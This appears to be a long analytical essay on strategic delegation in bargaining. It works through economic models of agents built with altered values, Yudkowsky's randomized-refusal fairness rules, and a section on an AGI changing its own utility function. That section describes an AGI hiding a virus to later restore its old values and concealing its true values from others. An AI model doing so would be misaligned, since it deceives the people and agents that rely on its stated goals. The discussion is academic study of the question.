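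The bargainer who moves first can determine the price. If the seller has already built an agent that values the item at 60, the buyer can respond with one that also values it at 60. This lowers the price from 80 to 60, but he can't get it back down to 50. If she had chosen 99, he could do no better than pay 99. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When the bargainers know each other's limits, the first to make an offer with these words wins, because the other can only accept or refuse.

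The advantage becomes a danger when the bargainers can't see each other's moves in time. In Schelling's variation, they send binding offers by letter, and each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale. A bargainer has an edge if the other side knows he can't be reached, because no message can stop him from committing himself and only the other side's restraint can prevent a stalemate. A maker known to build her agents without looking at what anyone else has built would have the same edge.

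Small errors in passing instructions to agents can narrow the range of outcomes. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, Burtraw (1993) studied agents who imperfectly receive instructions from their principals, the people they represent. Some pairs of agents fail to agree, and a procedure such as arbitration then settles the dispute. As he made the errors smaller, the outcome approached a single stable equilibrium out of the many that exist when instructions arrive without error. The principals' attitudes to risk still affected the outcome, though less than in the Nash solution without agents.

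A version of the sale shows how errors can have this effect. Suppose each maker aims for a particular valuation and misses by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If both aim for 80, the talks fail half the time. A failure costs the seller about 80 and the buyer only about 20, so the seller has more reason to leave a safety margin. The two makers' incentives balance only when they have equal amounts to lose, which happens at an average price of 50. The seller then aims for about 48 and the buyer for about 52, and the talks fail about once in 200 attempts. The same incentive pushed the shares towards equality in Rasmusen's model of toughness. But this result depends on the makers being equally accurate and each knowing how large the other's errors are.

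### Agents that shrink what there is to share

Matching agents in the sale change who gets the money without wasting any of it. The makers can lose more when the bargain also decides what to produce or who gets which goods. In Jones (1989), *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, two parties each choose a negotiator to divide two goods. Unless the parties have identical tastes, both send negotiators whose tastes differ from their own. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. The negotiators reach a deal that is efficient by their own tastes, but not necessarily by those of the parties.

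Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, worked out how bad this can get. In his model, two nations each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good, such as cutting carbon emissions, which benefits both. A nation's utility is

(total spent by both on the public good) + θ × ln(amount it keeps for the private good),

where ln is the natural logarithm and θ measures the taste for the private good. Suppose both leaders have a θ of 0.2. Without an agreement, each keeps 0.2 for health care and spends 0.8 on emissions, which gives each a utility of 1.28. Each ignores the benefit of its spending to the other nation, so both spend too little on emissions. If the leaders negotiate in person, each keeps only 0.1, and each nation's utility rises to 1.34.

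Now suppose each leader can send an agent whose tastes differ from the leader's own, and the agent also decides what the nation will do if the talks fail. Segendorff calls this strong delegation. An agent with a θ of 0.5 would keep half of its nation's resources after a failure. The other nation would then get less of the public good, so a breakdown would hurt it more and it concedes more. If only nation 1 sends such an agent, nation 1 keeps about 0.31 for health care and nation 2 keeps about 0.08. The table gives each nation's utility as its leader sees it, with nation 1 first.

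| | Nation 2's leader goes in person | Nation 2 sends an agent with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nation 1's leader goes in person** | 1.34, 1.34 | 1.10, 1.38 |
| **Nation 1 sends an agent with θ = 0.5** | 1.38, 1.10 | 1.22, 1.22 |

Each leader does better by sending the agent than by going in person, whatever the other leader does. But if both send agents, each nation gets 1.22, less than the 1.28 it would have had without talks. The agents compromise, so each nation keeps 0.25 instead of the 0.5 its agent would have kept if the talks had failed. That is still more than either leader would have kept without talks.

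Under what Segendorff calls weak delegation, the leaders take back the decision if the talks fail. With this arrangement, they choose milder agents with a θ of 0.28, and each nation gets 1.33. Segendorff proved that under weak delegation both leaders always do better than they would without talks, because each could have gone in person and got at least that much. He also proved that at least one leader does worse than if both had gone in person.

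In the model of a companion paper, *Delegation of Bargaining and Power* (1998), leaders choose how much authority to give their agents. In equilibrium they give them full authority because each leader wants the stronger threat, although at least one of them would be better off if neither could delegate.

Wage bargaining provides similar examples. Chatterjee and Saha (2013), in *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly*, found that when both sides delegate, the total to be shared shrinks so much that they can't both gain. Mukherjee and Saha (2024) modelled a firm that invests in its workers' productivity before negotiating wages with their union. If both use delegates, profits rise and the union loses. Both sides can gain if only the firm delegates, and this is the equilibrium outcome if the union has enough bargaining power and can commit itself not to delegate,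 which may be as hard as any other commitment.

Delegation can also help both sides if the contracts are flexible enough. Segendorff's leaders can choose only an agent's taste, whereas a contract can attach a different payment to each possible outcome. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) proved that if everyone can see the contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can become the only equilibrium of the game played through agents. (They exclude equilibria that rely on threats a player wouldn't carry out.) Their example is two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Such firms usually produce more than would maximise their combined profit, and suitable contracts can remove the incentive to do so. The theorem is less useful in the sale, because every price from 0 to 100 is already Pareto optimal and the makers disagree about which one they want.

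### What the gain depends on

Altered values can get an agent a better price only if they affect how it compares this deal with other deals or with no deal. The other side also has to know about the change, and the new values have to last until the agreement is final.

Some changes that look important don't meet the first condition. If the seller pays her agent a flat salary whether or not the item sells, she adds the same amount to every outcome, so the price stays at 50. If she cuts its commission from 10% to 5% and pays nothing for failure, she halves every payment, so the price still stays at 50. Both results follow from the first of Nash's properties, that equivalent forms of a utility function give the same agreement. This weakens Kirstein's suggestion that his model might help explain why estate agents in the United States earn a commission of only about 6%. A small share makes an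 agent tougher only when combined with a bonus for failure, and estate agents normally earn nothing if the house doesn't sell.

A preference can also be relevant but too strong. If the selling agent values the item more than the buyer does, the talks end, just as they would if the agent had exaggerated its value that much. An agent that sincerely holds that valuation can't lower it to reach a deal.

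### Values the other side cannot see

Schelling warned that giving up one's flexibility is pointless unless the other side can see and understand it. This condition is often easy to meet in politics. *Strategic Delegation and Centralised Climate Policy* (2017), a paper on international emissions permits, argues that the incentive to send an agent with different preferences comes entirely from the other side's ability to observe those preferences, and adds that senior political delegates usually have well-known agendas. The condition is harder to meet with an employment contract or a piece of software because these are easier to hide.

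Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined whether a hidden contract can still commit anyone, and argued that it can't change which outcomes are Nash equilibria, the kind of equilibrium found in the sale. The intuition is that the other side can't respond to terms it can't see. If the buyer is going to offer 50 whatever the contract contains, the seller wants an agent that accepts 50, and a secret instruction to hold out for more would only lose her the sale.

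Katz's result assumes that everyone knows an ideal contract is available, one that would solve the usual problems of motivating an employee and sharing risk. It also assumes that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. He expected these assumptions to fail in most cases. A firm might choose a pay scheme just to make its negotiator work hard, and the scheme might also make him reluctant to settle. The other side can then expect him to be tough without seeing the contract, because it knows why the firm would write one like that.

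Sequential games provide another way around the result. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a small example in which a proposer and a responder divide $6. The proposer can offer the responder $1 or $5, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. If the responder plays in person, she will take $1 because it is better than nothing, so the proposer offers $1.

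This game has another Nash equilibrium, in which she would refuse $1, so the proposer offers $5. It holds only because he never offers $1. Economists usually dismiss such equilibria, since she would accept $1 if he did offer it. But Katz's result is about Nash equilibria, so it includes this outcome among those that were already possible. An agent with the right contract really would refuse $1, so the contract can make the empty threat credible without contradicting Katz.

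Suppose the responder can hire an agent under either a tough or a soft contract. The tough contract pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while the soft one pays it for accepting either offer. The proposer can see that he faces an agent but not which contract it has. Offering $5 leaves him with $1 for certain. Offering $1 leaves him with $5 if the contract is soft and nothing if it is tough, so he should offer $5 if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least four in five.

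If the proposer believes that the contract is probably soft, hiring an agent wastes the responder's money, so she plays in person. Koçkesen and Ok find this belief implausible. A soft agent would do only what the responder could have done herself for free, so the proposer should conclude that she had a better reason to hire an agent. If he reasons this way, he offers $5, and hiring the agent was worth the cost.

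They proved a general version for games in which only one side can hire an agent and the players move in turn, each seeing the earlier moves. Suppose the game without agents has a Nash equilibrium that the hiring side prefers to the usual outcome, and in which the other side acts sensibly at every point. If hiring is cheap enough, and beliefs about an unexpected agent must be reasonable in roughly the way just described, the side that can hire will always do so and gain by it.

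The argument depends on the responder choosing to send an agent and giving something up to do so. If people routinely send agents to save time, an agent's arrival is weak evidence that its contract is tough. If a seller would have used a software agent anyway, her use of one gives the buyer little reason to think that she altered its values.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also studied games in which hidden delegation can be part of an equilibrium. Koçkesen showed in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) that when both sides can sign hidden contracts, the agents can sustain any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each principal more than he could guarantee himself. This can lead to cooperation that the principals couldn't achieve in person, but also to one side exploiting the other. In a sale where the buyer makes a single offer, each side can guarantee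 itself only 0, so almost any price is possible. Hidden contracts may therefore matter a great deal, but a buyer can't learn much from the theory about how they will affect the price.

### Contracts that can be cancelled

Schelling saw a weakness in the bet over the house. The seller can find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening to accept $16,000 if he refuses. The third party would get nothing from a sale at $16,000, so he should take the money, which frees the buyer to pay up to $20,000. The $5,000 penalty was only a transfer, so everyone can gain by agreeing to cancel it. The bet still binds the buyer if the third party is hard to reach, or if the buyer has made bets with so many people that settling with them all would cost too much.

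Kirstein's agent has the same problem. Suppose the buyer offers 50 and refuses to go higher. If the talks fail, the seller gets nothing and owes her agent a bonus of 6. She would rather pay the agent 7 to accept, which leaves her with 43. A buyer who expects her to do this can hold out, and the contract no longer protects her. Koçkesen and Ok therefore assume that the principal and the agent can't renegotiate once the game has begun.

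An agent that sincerely values the item has no contract to cancel, but its maker may be able to replace, retrain or overrule it. A buyer who knows this will wait for the maker to step in. The maker must therefore be unable to intervene, or have too much to lose by doing so. Segendorff gives the example of a president whose policy the population could reverse only through mass protests that would cause a political crisis. Schelling's example is a purchasing agent whose directors have ordered him to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. The restriction only has to last longer than the negotiation.

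Once a seller has changed her own values, nobody on her side wants to go back to valuing the item at 0, so the buyer has nobody to appeal to. This makes the change a stronger commitment than a contract, but also harder to escape if the buyer has committed himself too.

### An AI that changes its own values

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have reason to change its own values. Theorists usually expect an AGI to protect its goals. One that wants paperclips would normally reject a switch to wanting thumbtacks, because fewer paperclips would result. Miller and colleagues accept this reasoning but see an exception when the change makes others treat the AGI better. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already suggested in 2008 that an AI might deter attackers by giving itself a desire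 for revenge, even when taking revenge would set back its other goals.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI may benefit more from having different values than from acting as if it had them. An unaltered AGI could do whatever the altered one would, but others may respond to its utility function as well as to its actions. In the sale, an unaltered seller could refuse 50, but a buyer who can see that the item is worth nothing to her will expect her to give in.

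They set out three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an AGI would want to make such a change:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can observe at least part of its utility function.

An AGI that had quickly become by far the most powerful agent would not meet the second condition, and would have little reason to change its values. As for the third, an AGI could show others its code, or let a program examine the code and reveal only the utility function. Its behaviour would also reveal some of its values. Once agents can prove their values, keeping them secret may look suspicious. A seller that values the item at 60 has good reason to prove it, so a buyer may assume that a seller that won't prove its value is hiding a lower one.

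Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents splitting $100, where both get nothing if they can't agree. An AGI that would find any share below 80% extremely unpleasant will probably get at least $80 from an ordinary opponent. Two such AGIs bargaining with each other would get nothing. Miller and colleagues conclude that it is very uncertain how an AGI would change itself to gain an advantage in negotiations.

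This uncertainty weakens their more dramatic prediction that many AGIs competing for survival might give up almost all their original goals in favour of whatever best influences other agents. They assume that the AGIs have the same technology, that falling slightly behind is fatal, and that they can't agree to limit the competition. In their model, an AGI gains more resources the more weight it gives to influencing others, so competition pushes the weight towards 100%. That may be right if AGIs are competing to be trustworthy partners. But when they compete over shares, the benefit of a tougher utility function depends on who else has one. In the paper's example of "Aggressive" and "Passive" utility functions, two aggressive agents waste resources fighting, and the population settles into a mixture of the two types.

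The AGI may also have better ways to commit itself than changing its own values. It could sign a contract, as Schelling's buyer did, or build a separate agent for one negotiation. If it changes itself, the new values persist after the negotiation and can lead it to act against its original ones. Suppose the seller alters herself and sells the item for 80, which is 30 more than she would otherwise have received. If she then sees an identical item on sale for 55, she will buy it. By her original values she has wasted 55, nearly twice what the alteration earned her.

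Repeated changes can do more damage than a single one, because an agent can willingly accept each change and end up hating what it first valued. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both change themselves to value the two products equally. A powerful third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their equal values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree.

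The AGI could have protected itself by making its new utility function forbid any later change that would be worse by the original one. But an AGI that changes its values to win an ally's trust also has to show that the new values are secure, and the ally will trust it less if its old values still influence which changes it can make.

Miller and colleagues also describe how an AGI could get the benefit of new values without keeping them. It could change its utility function after hiding a device, perhaps a computer virus near its own code, that would later restore the old one. The device would have to work against the AGI's will, because the altered AGI would prefer its new values. The altered AGI would also know that its earlier self had a motive to plant such a device, so it would use resources to search for one. Other agents would suspect one too and trust the change less. Both the search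 and the distrust would reduce what the AGI can gain by changing.

How much the suspicion matters depends on what the change was for. An ally who expects years of cooperation loses a great deal if the old values return. A buyer in a single sale only needs to know what the agent will accept while he is bargaining with it. Suppose he discovers that the agent's valuation will drop from 60 back to 0 at midnight. If he needs the item today, he still pays 80, because the agent will still refuse 50. If he can wait until tomorrow, he pays 50.

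## Bargaining with the maker's values or with the agent's own

Suppose the buyer knows that the seller gave her agent a valuation of 60 to raise the price, and that she can't change the agent before the talks end. He still has to choose between the present-values rule, which uses the agent's valuation of 60, and the original-values rule, which uses the seller's valuation of 0.

### The case for the agent's own values

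Only the agent has to agree to the sale, and the buyer would give up a gain of 20 by holding out for 50. The seller's motives make no difference. The seller has already built the agent by the time the buyer meets it, and refusing its price won't undo that.

This reasoning follows causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action with the best effects. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies the theory to a game in which one player proposes a split of $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, co-wrote *planecrash*, the serial that inspired Udell's notes.) Under the theory, the responder should accept $1, because $1 is better than nothing. If the responder is certain to refuse anything below $9, the proposer should offer $9 for the same reason. The buyer who pays 80 makes a similar concession.

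The present-values rule also means the buyer doesn't have to investigate anyone's past, and it still makes sense where nobody altered values to win a better deal. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which developers deal with an AI called Alex that wants reward. They ask Alex what it wants, run experiments to check, and give it whatever they can easily provide. Alex answers honestly because the developers have convincingly promised to give it those things. Since the developers made Alex, using the maker's values instead of Alex's would mean bargaining with themselves.

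In the sale, though, the agent exists because the buyer is willing to pay it. If the seller knows that the buyer follows the present-values rule, she can build an agent that values the item at 99, and he will pay 99.5. Haggling harder doesn't solve the problem. Even if he bargains the first agent down to the lowest price it would accept, the seller collects 60, which is 10 more than she would have got in person.

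### The case for the maker's values

The original-values rule is meant to influence the seller before she builds an agent. If she expects the buyer to offer 50 no matter whom she sends, she does better to go in person and collect 50 than to send an agent that values the item at 60, which would refuse the offer and earn her nothing. The buyer then also gains 50, compared with 20 if he had paid the agent's price. He misses out on a deal only when a seller fails to foresee his policy or ignores it.

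Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many sellers respond to his policy. Suppose some of the sellers he meets learn the policy and come in person if that pays better, while the rest send the agent regardless. Paying 80 to every agent earns him 20 each time. Insisting on 50 earns him 50 from each seller who responds and nothing from the others, so insisting is better if more than 40% respond.

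Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9 out of $10. He argues that a proposer who believes somebody designed the robot should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. If simple programs always got what they demanded, any agent able to rewrite itself could become one. He doesn't extend this to natural features of the environment. A farmer shouldn't refuse a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since refusing won't increase the yield. This is an argument for Shlomi's view of successor agents.

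People seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky quotes one set of results in which responders accepted only 27% of $2 offers. He also cites Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), who found that people are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter has barred the proposer from offering more. Their share is just as small in both cases, so a dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain the difference. The results fit the idea that people refuse low offers to discourage others from choosing to make them, but they also fit resentment of a proposer who could have been more generous. None of these proposers had altered anyone's values.

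A causal decision theorist will object that refusing can't influence a choice the seller has already made. Yudkowsky replies using logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent also considers how others have predicted its reasoning. If the seller worked out how the buyer would respond before building the agent, then his way of deciding affected what she built, even though he acts later. The two theories differ less if the buyer can plan ahead. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) points out that causal decision theorists can commit in advance to any policy that benefits them. The buyer could therefore adopt the original-values rule for purely causal reasons, if he does so before the seller chooses her agent.

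### Accepting some of the time

The buyer can also discourage the seller without giving up every sale. The method comes from Yudkowsky's work on a different problem, in which two people honestly disagree about what is fair.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined two players who can read each other's code before playing four rounds of a game. If both cooperate throughout, each scores 12, which he takes to be the fair result. If neither ever cooperates, each scores 8. Suppose one player will agree only to a deal that gives her 14 and her partner 9. Yudkowsky thinks the partner should refuse, even though he would gain 1 by accepting, because otherwise anyone who can predict his choice will offer him only that deal.

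Yudkowsky would let him accept a deal that gave him 10 and her 11. Both would get less than the 12 he considers fair, so she would have no reason to exaggerate what she thought was fair. The general rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one.

In his 2016 article, Yudkowsky achieves the same effect by having the responder refuse at random. If a fair share of the $10 is $5, the responder accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

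(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of about 83%. The proposer would keep $6 if the responder accepts, so the proposer expects about $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The responder expects about $3.32. Yudkowsky presents this rule as an informal suggestion and says that nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles. He designed it in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that a rule which always picks a Pareto optimal outcome rewards some lies. Yudkowsky's rule gives up a little efficiency to remove that reward.

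Udell's policy in *Abadarian Trades* uses the same idea. To apply it to the made agent, the buyer takes 50 as the most the seller should be able to expect. At a price of 80, he should accept with a probability just under 50/80, or 5/8, which keeps her expected earnings just under 50. He gains 20 if he accepts and nothing otherwise, so his expected gain is about 12.5.

| What happens | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
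|---|---|---|
| The seller comes in person | 50 | 50 |
| She sends the agent and the buyer pays 80 | 80 | 20 |
| She sends the agent and the buyer insists on 50 | 0 | 0 |
| She sends the agent and the buyer accepts 80 with probability just under 5/8 | just under 50 | about 12.5 |

This makes the policy less risky than insisting on 50. It beats always paying 80 if more than 20% of sellers respond to it by coming in person, whereas insisting on 50 needs more than 40%. But a seller who expects almost 50 from the agent has only a slight reason to come in person, and at a probability of exactly 5/8 she would have none. A commenter on the 2013 post warned about "pirates", players who, when two choices are equally good for them, pick the one that hurts the other side more. Keeping the probability a little below 5/8 gives even a pirate a reason to come in person.

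The policy causes little loss when the alteration is small. Udell similarly expected it to cause little loss to traders who nearly agree about fairness. The next table shows what happens if the seller's agent has different valuations and asks for the price that would be fair by its own values.

| Agent's valuation | Price it asks | Highest probability of accepting | Buyer expects | Buyer's gain if he always pays |
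|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 96% | 46 | 48 |
| 20 | 60 | 83% | 33 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 20 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

These probabilities assume that a refusal ends the matter. If the seller can send the agent back once and the buyer again accepts with probability 5/8, she sells about 86% of the time and gets 68.75 on average. The buyer must therefore make his refusal final or accept less often each time. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that a bargainer must take account of the other side's costs and other opportunities. If building the agent costs the seller 10, for example, the buyer can accept 80 up to 75% of the time, because she still nets no more than 50 on average.

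### Whose gain the buyer should limit

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the buyer should refuse 80 at least three times in eight if he limits the seller's gain, but always accept it if he limits the agent's. The formula doesn't specify whose gain to limit, but Yudkowsky's robot example implicitly favours limiting the maker's, since the aim is to stop anyone from profiting by designing such a robot.

Suppose the buyer limits only the seller's gain, by accepting each price above 50 just often enough to leave the seller with 50 on average. The seller then does equally well at any of these prices, but the agent does better at higher ones. If the agent asks for 80, the buyer accepts five times in eight, and the rest of the time the agent keeps an item it values at 60, so its average is 72.5. If it asks for 100, the buyer accepts half the time, and the agent's average rises to 80. The agent loses much less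 from a refusal than the seller does, so it asks for 100 and the buyer gains nothing.

The buyer therefore has to give the agent a reason not to ask for more than 80. If he accepts 80 with probability 5/8, the agent gains 12.5 on average by its own values. The agent gains 40 from each sale at 100, so he must accept 100 less than 5/16 of the time to make it the less attractive price. So even a buyer who uses the seller's values to decide whether a price is fair needs the agent's values to predict what the agent will do.

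### When makers don't respond

The original-values rule depends on sellers foreseeing it, and DiGiovanni doubts that bargainers can rely on such foresight. He argues that the common advice to commit to a fair demand, and to refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are, solves the bargaining problem only if virtually all capable agents follow it or the other side adapts to it. He finds neither assumption plausible. Someone who follows the advice has deliberately refused to adapt to the other side's demands, so the other side may well refuse to adapt too. Likewise, a seller might decide that many buyers will pay once the agent exists, and build it without considering what any particular buyer will do.

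If enough buyers would pay, she is right. Suppose half of all buyers always pay 80. She expects 40 from these buyers alone, so the others can deter her only by accepting less than 25% of the time, which reduces their expected gain to below 5. If more than 5/8 of buyers always pay, she expects over 50 even if all the others always refuse. Each buyer who refuses helps to protect all the rest but is the only one who gives up the gain from that purchase.

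Yudkowsky discusses the same difficulty in the $10 game. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time. The proposer then earns $4.90 on average, just less than the $5 from a fair offer. But if more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts 90% of the time, the proposer earns more on average by offering $3. He suggests this might explain why people punish low offers more harshly than his formula requires.

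Even a seller who would respond to the policy has to learn of it in time. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying each other's actions takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two conflict, but might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

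The buyer also has to convince sellers that he will keep to the policy. Once the agent is in front of him, he can gain 20 by breaking it once. DiGiovanni notes that it may be especially hard to verify a commitment about what someone would have done in different circumstances. A policy of accepting 5/8 of the time is even harder to check, because a single acceptance is also consistent with always paying. The buyer could show his policy with a long public record, or have an outsider run the lottery.

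These objections matter most for a stranger who makes a single purchase, and less for a large firm that publishes its purchasing rules or for software whose code sellers can read. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because extreme demands are riskier than fair ones, but he objects that people are too confident that a fair policy guarantees that they will.

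### Makers who are gone and agents who aren't to blame

If the seller altered her own values, or died after building the agent, the buyer can no longer deprive her of anything by refusing. But his policy could have influenced her choice, because she made it while she still cared about the result. If buyers made an exception for sellers who were gone, a seller could exploit it by handing the agent to an independent trust that will pay her children, then pointing out that the agent has no owner left to deter. Buyers should therefore limit what the seller expected to gain, judged by the values she held when she made her choice.

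This reply doesn't help a buyer who adopts the rule too late. If the seller built the agent last year and could not have predicted a policy the buyer chose this morning, the buyer's refusal can influence only future sellers. A buyer who will never meet another made agent, and whose choice nobody will hear about, has no such reason to refuse. He should pay 80, unless he thinks the seller correctly predicted how someone like him would reason.

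Another difficulty is that the agent may lose a favorable deal because of what its maker did, though it didn't choose its values. At a price of 80, it would gain 20 by those values. In the sale, this loss is fairly easy to justify. The buyer doesn't owe the agent a purchase, and if he refuses, the agent keeps an item it prizes. If he accepts with probability 5/8, the agent still gains 12.5 on average.

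The answer is less satisfying if the agent would suffer without a deal. Suppose the seller built an agent that would be in agony unless it sold the item for 80. A buyer who cares about its suffering has a reason to pay apart from wanting the item. But if buyers always pay, sellers have a motive to build more agents that suffer. The buyer can use the original-values rule to avoid rewarding the seller, but the rule doesn't specify how much weight he should give to the suffering of an agent that already exists.

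The rule would also be too broad if it penalised every change to an agent's values, because some changes don't get the maker better terms. For example, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes adding goals that would ideally leave the agent responding to threats as it did before. The rule is meant to stop makers from gaining by altering values, so it gives no reason to refuse a deal when the maker gains nothing from the change.

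### Makers who had makers

An agent's maker may itself be an agent that someone else built. Suppose the buyer uses the values of whoever built the agent he is facing, and looks no further back. The seller can get round this by building an agent that values the item at 60 and having it build a copy of itself to do the bargaining. The copy's maker sincerely values the item at 60, so the buyer pays 80.

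Tracing values back to their original source doesn't work either. The seller's wants come from her upbringing, her employers and her earlier choices. If the seller is a company, its founders chose its goals, and their wants have a history too. Something else shaped the values of everyone in this chain, so no one's values are obviously the original ones.

The rule is meant to remove the profit from altering values, so the buyer can look back past every change that someone made to get better terms and stop when he reaches values that nobody chose for that reason. In the sale with two agents, this takes him past the copy and the first agent to the seller, who values the item at 0.

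This test requires the buyer to know why people made each change, and their motives may be mixed. Suppose a developer trained an agent to be careful with its owner's property, so the agent values the item at 40. The owner, who values the item at 0, then raises the agent's valuation to 60 to get a better price. If the buyer undoes only the owner's change, he treats the item as worth 40 to the agent, which makes the fair price 70, and he can accept 80 with a probability of up to 7/8. If he also undoes the developer's change, the limit is 5/8. If he decides that the owner, too, was only being careful, he undoes neither change and accepts 80 every time.

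Some makers in the chain may have wanted better terms but couldn't have foreseen how today's buyers would respond. Perhaps the seller's grandfather taught his family to be stubborn to help them haggle. The buyer's refusal to deal with her on those terms can't have influenced the grandfather unless he thought about how buyers would react to stubborn families. So for deterrence, the buyer can also stop tracing the chain at anyone who couldn't have taken the buyer's policy into account.

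Natural selection is a harder case. Yudkowsky suggests that people may have evolved to refuse unfair offers because of how others respond to such refusals. No one designed this trait or predicted what buyers would do. But if buyers consistently refused to give stubborn people better terms, stubbornness might become less common over many generations. One buyer's refusal would contribute far too little to that change to justify losing a gain of 20.

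Kokotajlo's transparent AIs could settle many of these cases by reading each other's logs. The logs might show that the first selling agent built a copy of itself only to hide its origin. The logs would help less if the maker had several reasons for a change and didn't know which one was decisive.

### When both sides blame the other

The buyer can alter values as well. Suppose he sends an agent that values the item at 60, although it is worth 100 to him. If both sides use the agents' present values, the item sells for 60. But each side may want to use its own agent's present values and undo the change to the other agent's. The seller's side then uses 60 for itself and 100 for the buyer, and asks for 80. The buyer's side uses 0 for the seller and 60 for itself, and offers 30. Each thinks it is applying the original-values rule, and they don't trade.

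The agents could still make some sales if each refused only some of the time, at random. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Armstrong proposed that each player get what the other considers that player's fair share. Here the buyer's side thinks the seller deserves 30, and the seller's side thinks the buyer deserves 100 − 80, or 20. If the agents trade at 60 half the time, the seller gets 30 on average and the buyer gets 20. This is better than no trade, but it wastes half of the 100 they could have shared.

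Applying the rule to both sides would remove the disagreement about what is fair. The fair price given both sides' original values is 50. The seller's agent would still refuse that price, so the rule has to influence the makers before they build their agents.

The seller may also object that the buyer's rule is a kind of alteration, since a buyer who values the item at 100 but turns it down at 80 acts like someone who values it at less than 80. She may ask why she should respect his refusal to pay if he doesn't respect her agent's refusal to sell. One answer is that he is only trying to restore the price of 50 that the two would have reached in person, while she built her agent to get more. If he used the same policy to hold out for 30, he would be doing what she did. But this answer works only if they agree on what each valued before anyone changed anything, and each has a reason to dispute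 the other's account.

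## Not knowing whether or how values were changed

So far the buyer has known that the seller built her agent to raise the price. More often he would only suspect it. Suppose he can read the agent's present values, perhaps by inspecting its code, and finds that it sincerely values the item at 60. He can't tell whether the seller also values the item at 60, in which case 80 is a fair price, or values it at 0 and raised the agent's valuation to get more money from him.

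### What suspicion costs genuine sellers

These numbers extend the sale example for illustration and don't come from a published model. A share q of sellers are genuine, meaning they value the item at 60. The rest value it at 0 and can either sell in person for 50 or build an agent that values it at 60. They know the buyer's policy and do whatever pays better.

If the buyer always pays 80, every seller who can build an agent does so, and he gains 20 from each sale. If he accepts 80 with a probability just under 5/8, which keeps a maker's average takings just below 50, the would-be builders come in person and he gains 50 from each of them. A genuine seller still asks for 80, so he gains 20 from her five times in eight, or 12.5 on average. His expected gain is about

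12.5q + 50(1 − q),

which is more than 20 as long as q is below 0.8. Suspicion therefore pays unless more than four sellers in five are genuine.

When the buyer knew that every agent had been altered, this policy needed more than 20% of sellers to respond to it. The threshold is the same because a genuine seller and a maker who ignores the policy both ask for 80 whatever the buyer does, so they affect his finances in the same way.

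The deterrence policy hurts genuine sellers because three in eight of their sales fail. Each failed sale loses a gain of 40, so a genuine seller and the buyer each lose 7.5 on average. In return, the buyer pays less when she buys from other people, but the genuine seller gets nothing.

The threshold rises with the agent's valuation. If genuine sellers and made agents both value the item at v, the fair price is halfway between v and 100, and the buyer does better by being suspicious when q is below that price divided by 100. For a valuation of 20, the price is 60 and the threshold is 0.6. For a valuation of 99, the threshold is 0.995, so the buyer should be suspicious of such agents even if nearly all of them are genuine.

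If the policy works perfectly, nobody builds an agent, and every seller who asks for 80 is genuine. The buyer then turns away people he knows to be honest. He has to keep doing so, because people would start building agents again once they learned that he accepted everyone. A buyer who judges each seller only by the chance that she is cheating will abandon the policy as soon as it succeeds.

The same policy deters liars. A seller who values the item at 0 and claims to value it at 60 gets 80 if the buyer accepts and would have got 50 by being honest. If he accepts with probability a, honesty pays when

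80a < 50,

which is also the condition for deterring a builder. This fits Shlomi's guess, in his exchange with Kokotajlo, that a solution to the problem of successor agents would probably also work for ordinary dishonesty. But after a refusal, a liar can come back and admit that she would take 50, and a maker can turn up in person. If the buyer then agrees to 50, trying for 80 first earns either of them 68.75 on average, so he has to turn both away for good.

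### Catching some of the makers

An inspection can reduce the need for random refusals. Suppose it exposes an altered agent with probability d, and the buyer refuses to deal with any maker he catches. A maker who builds an agent then expects (1 − d) × 80, which falls to 50 when d reaches 3/8. Above that, she does better in person, so the buyer can accept every agent that passes, and genuine sellers lose nothing. If the inspection catches only 20% of altered agents, he can accept up to 78% of those that pass, compared with 62.5% of agents without an inspection.

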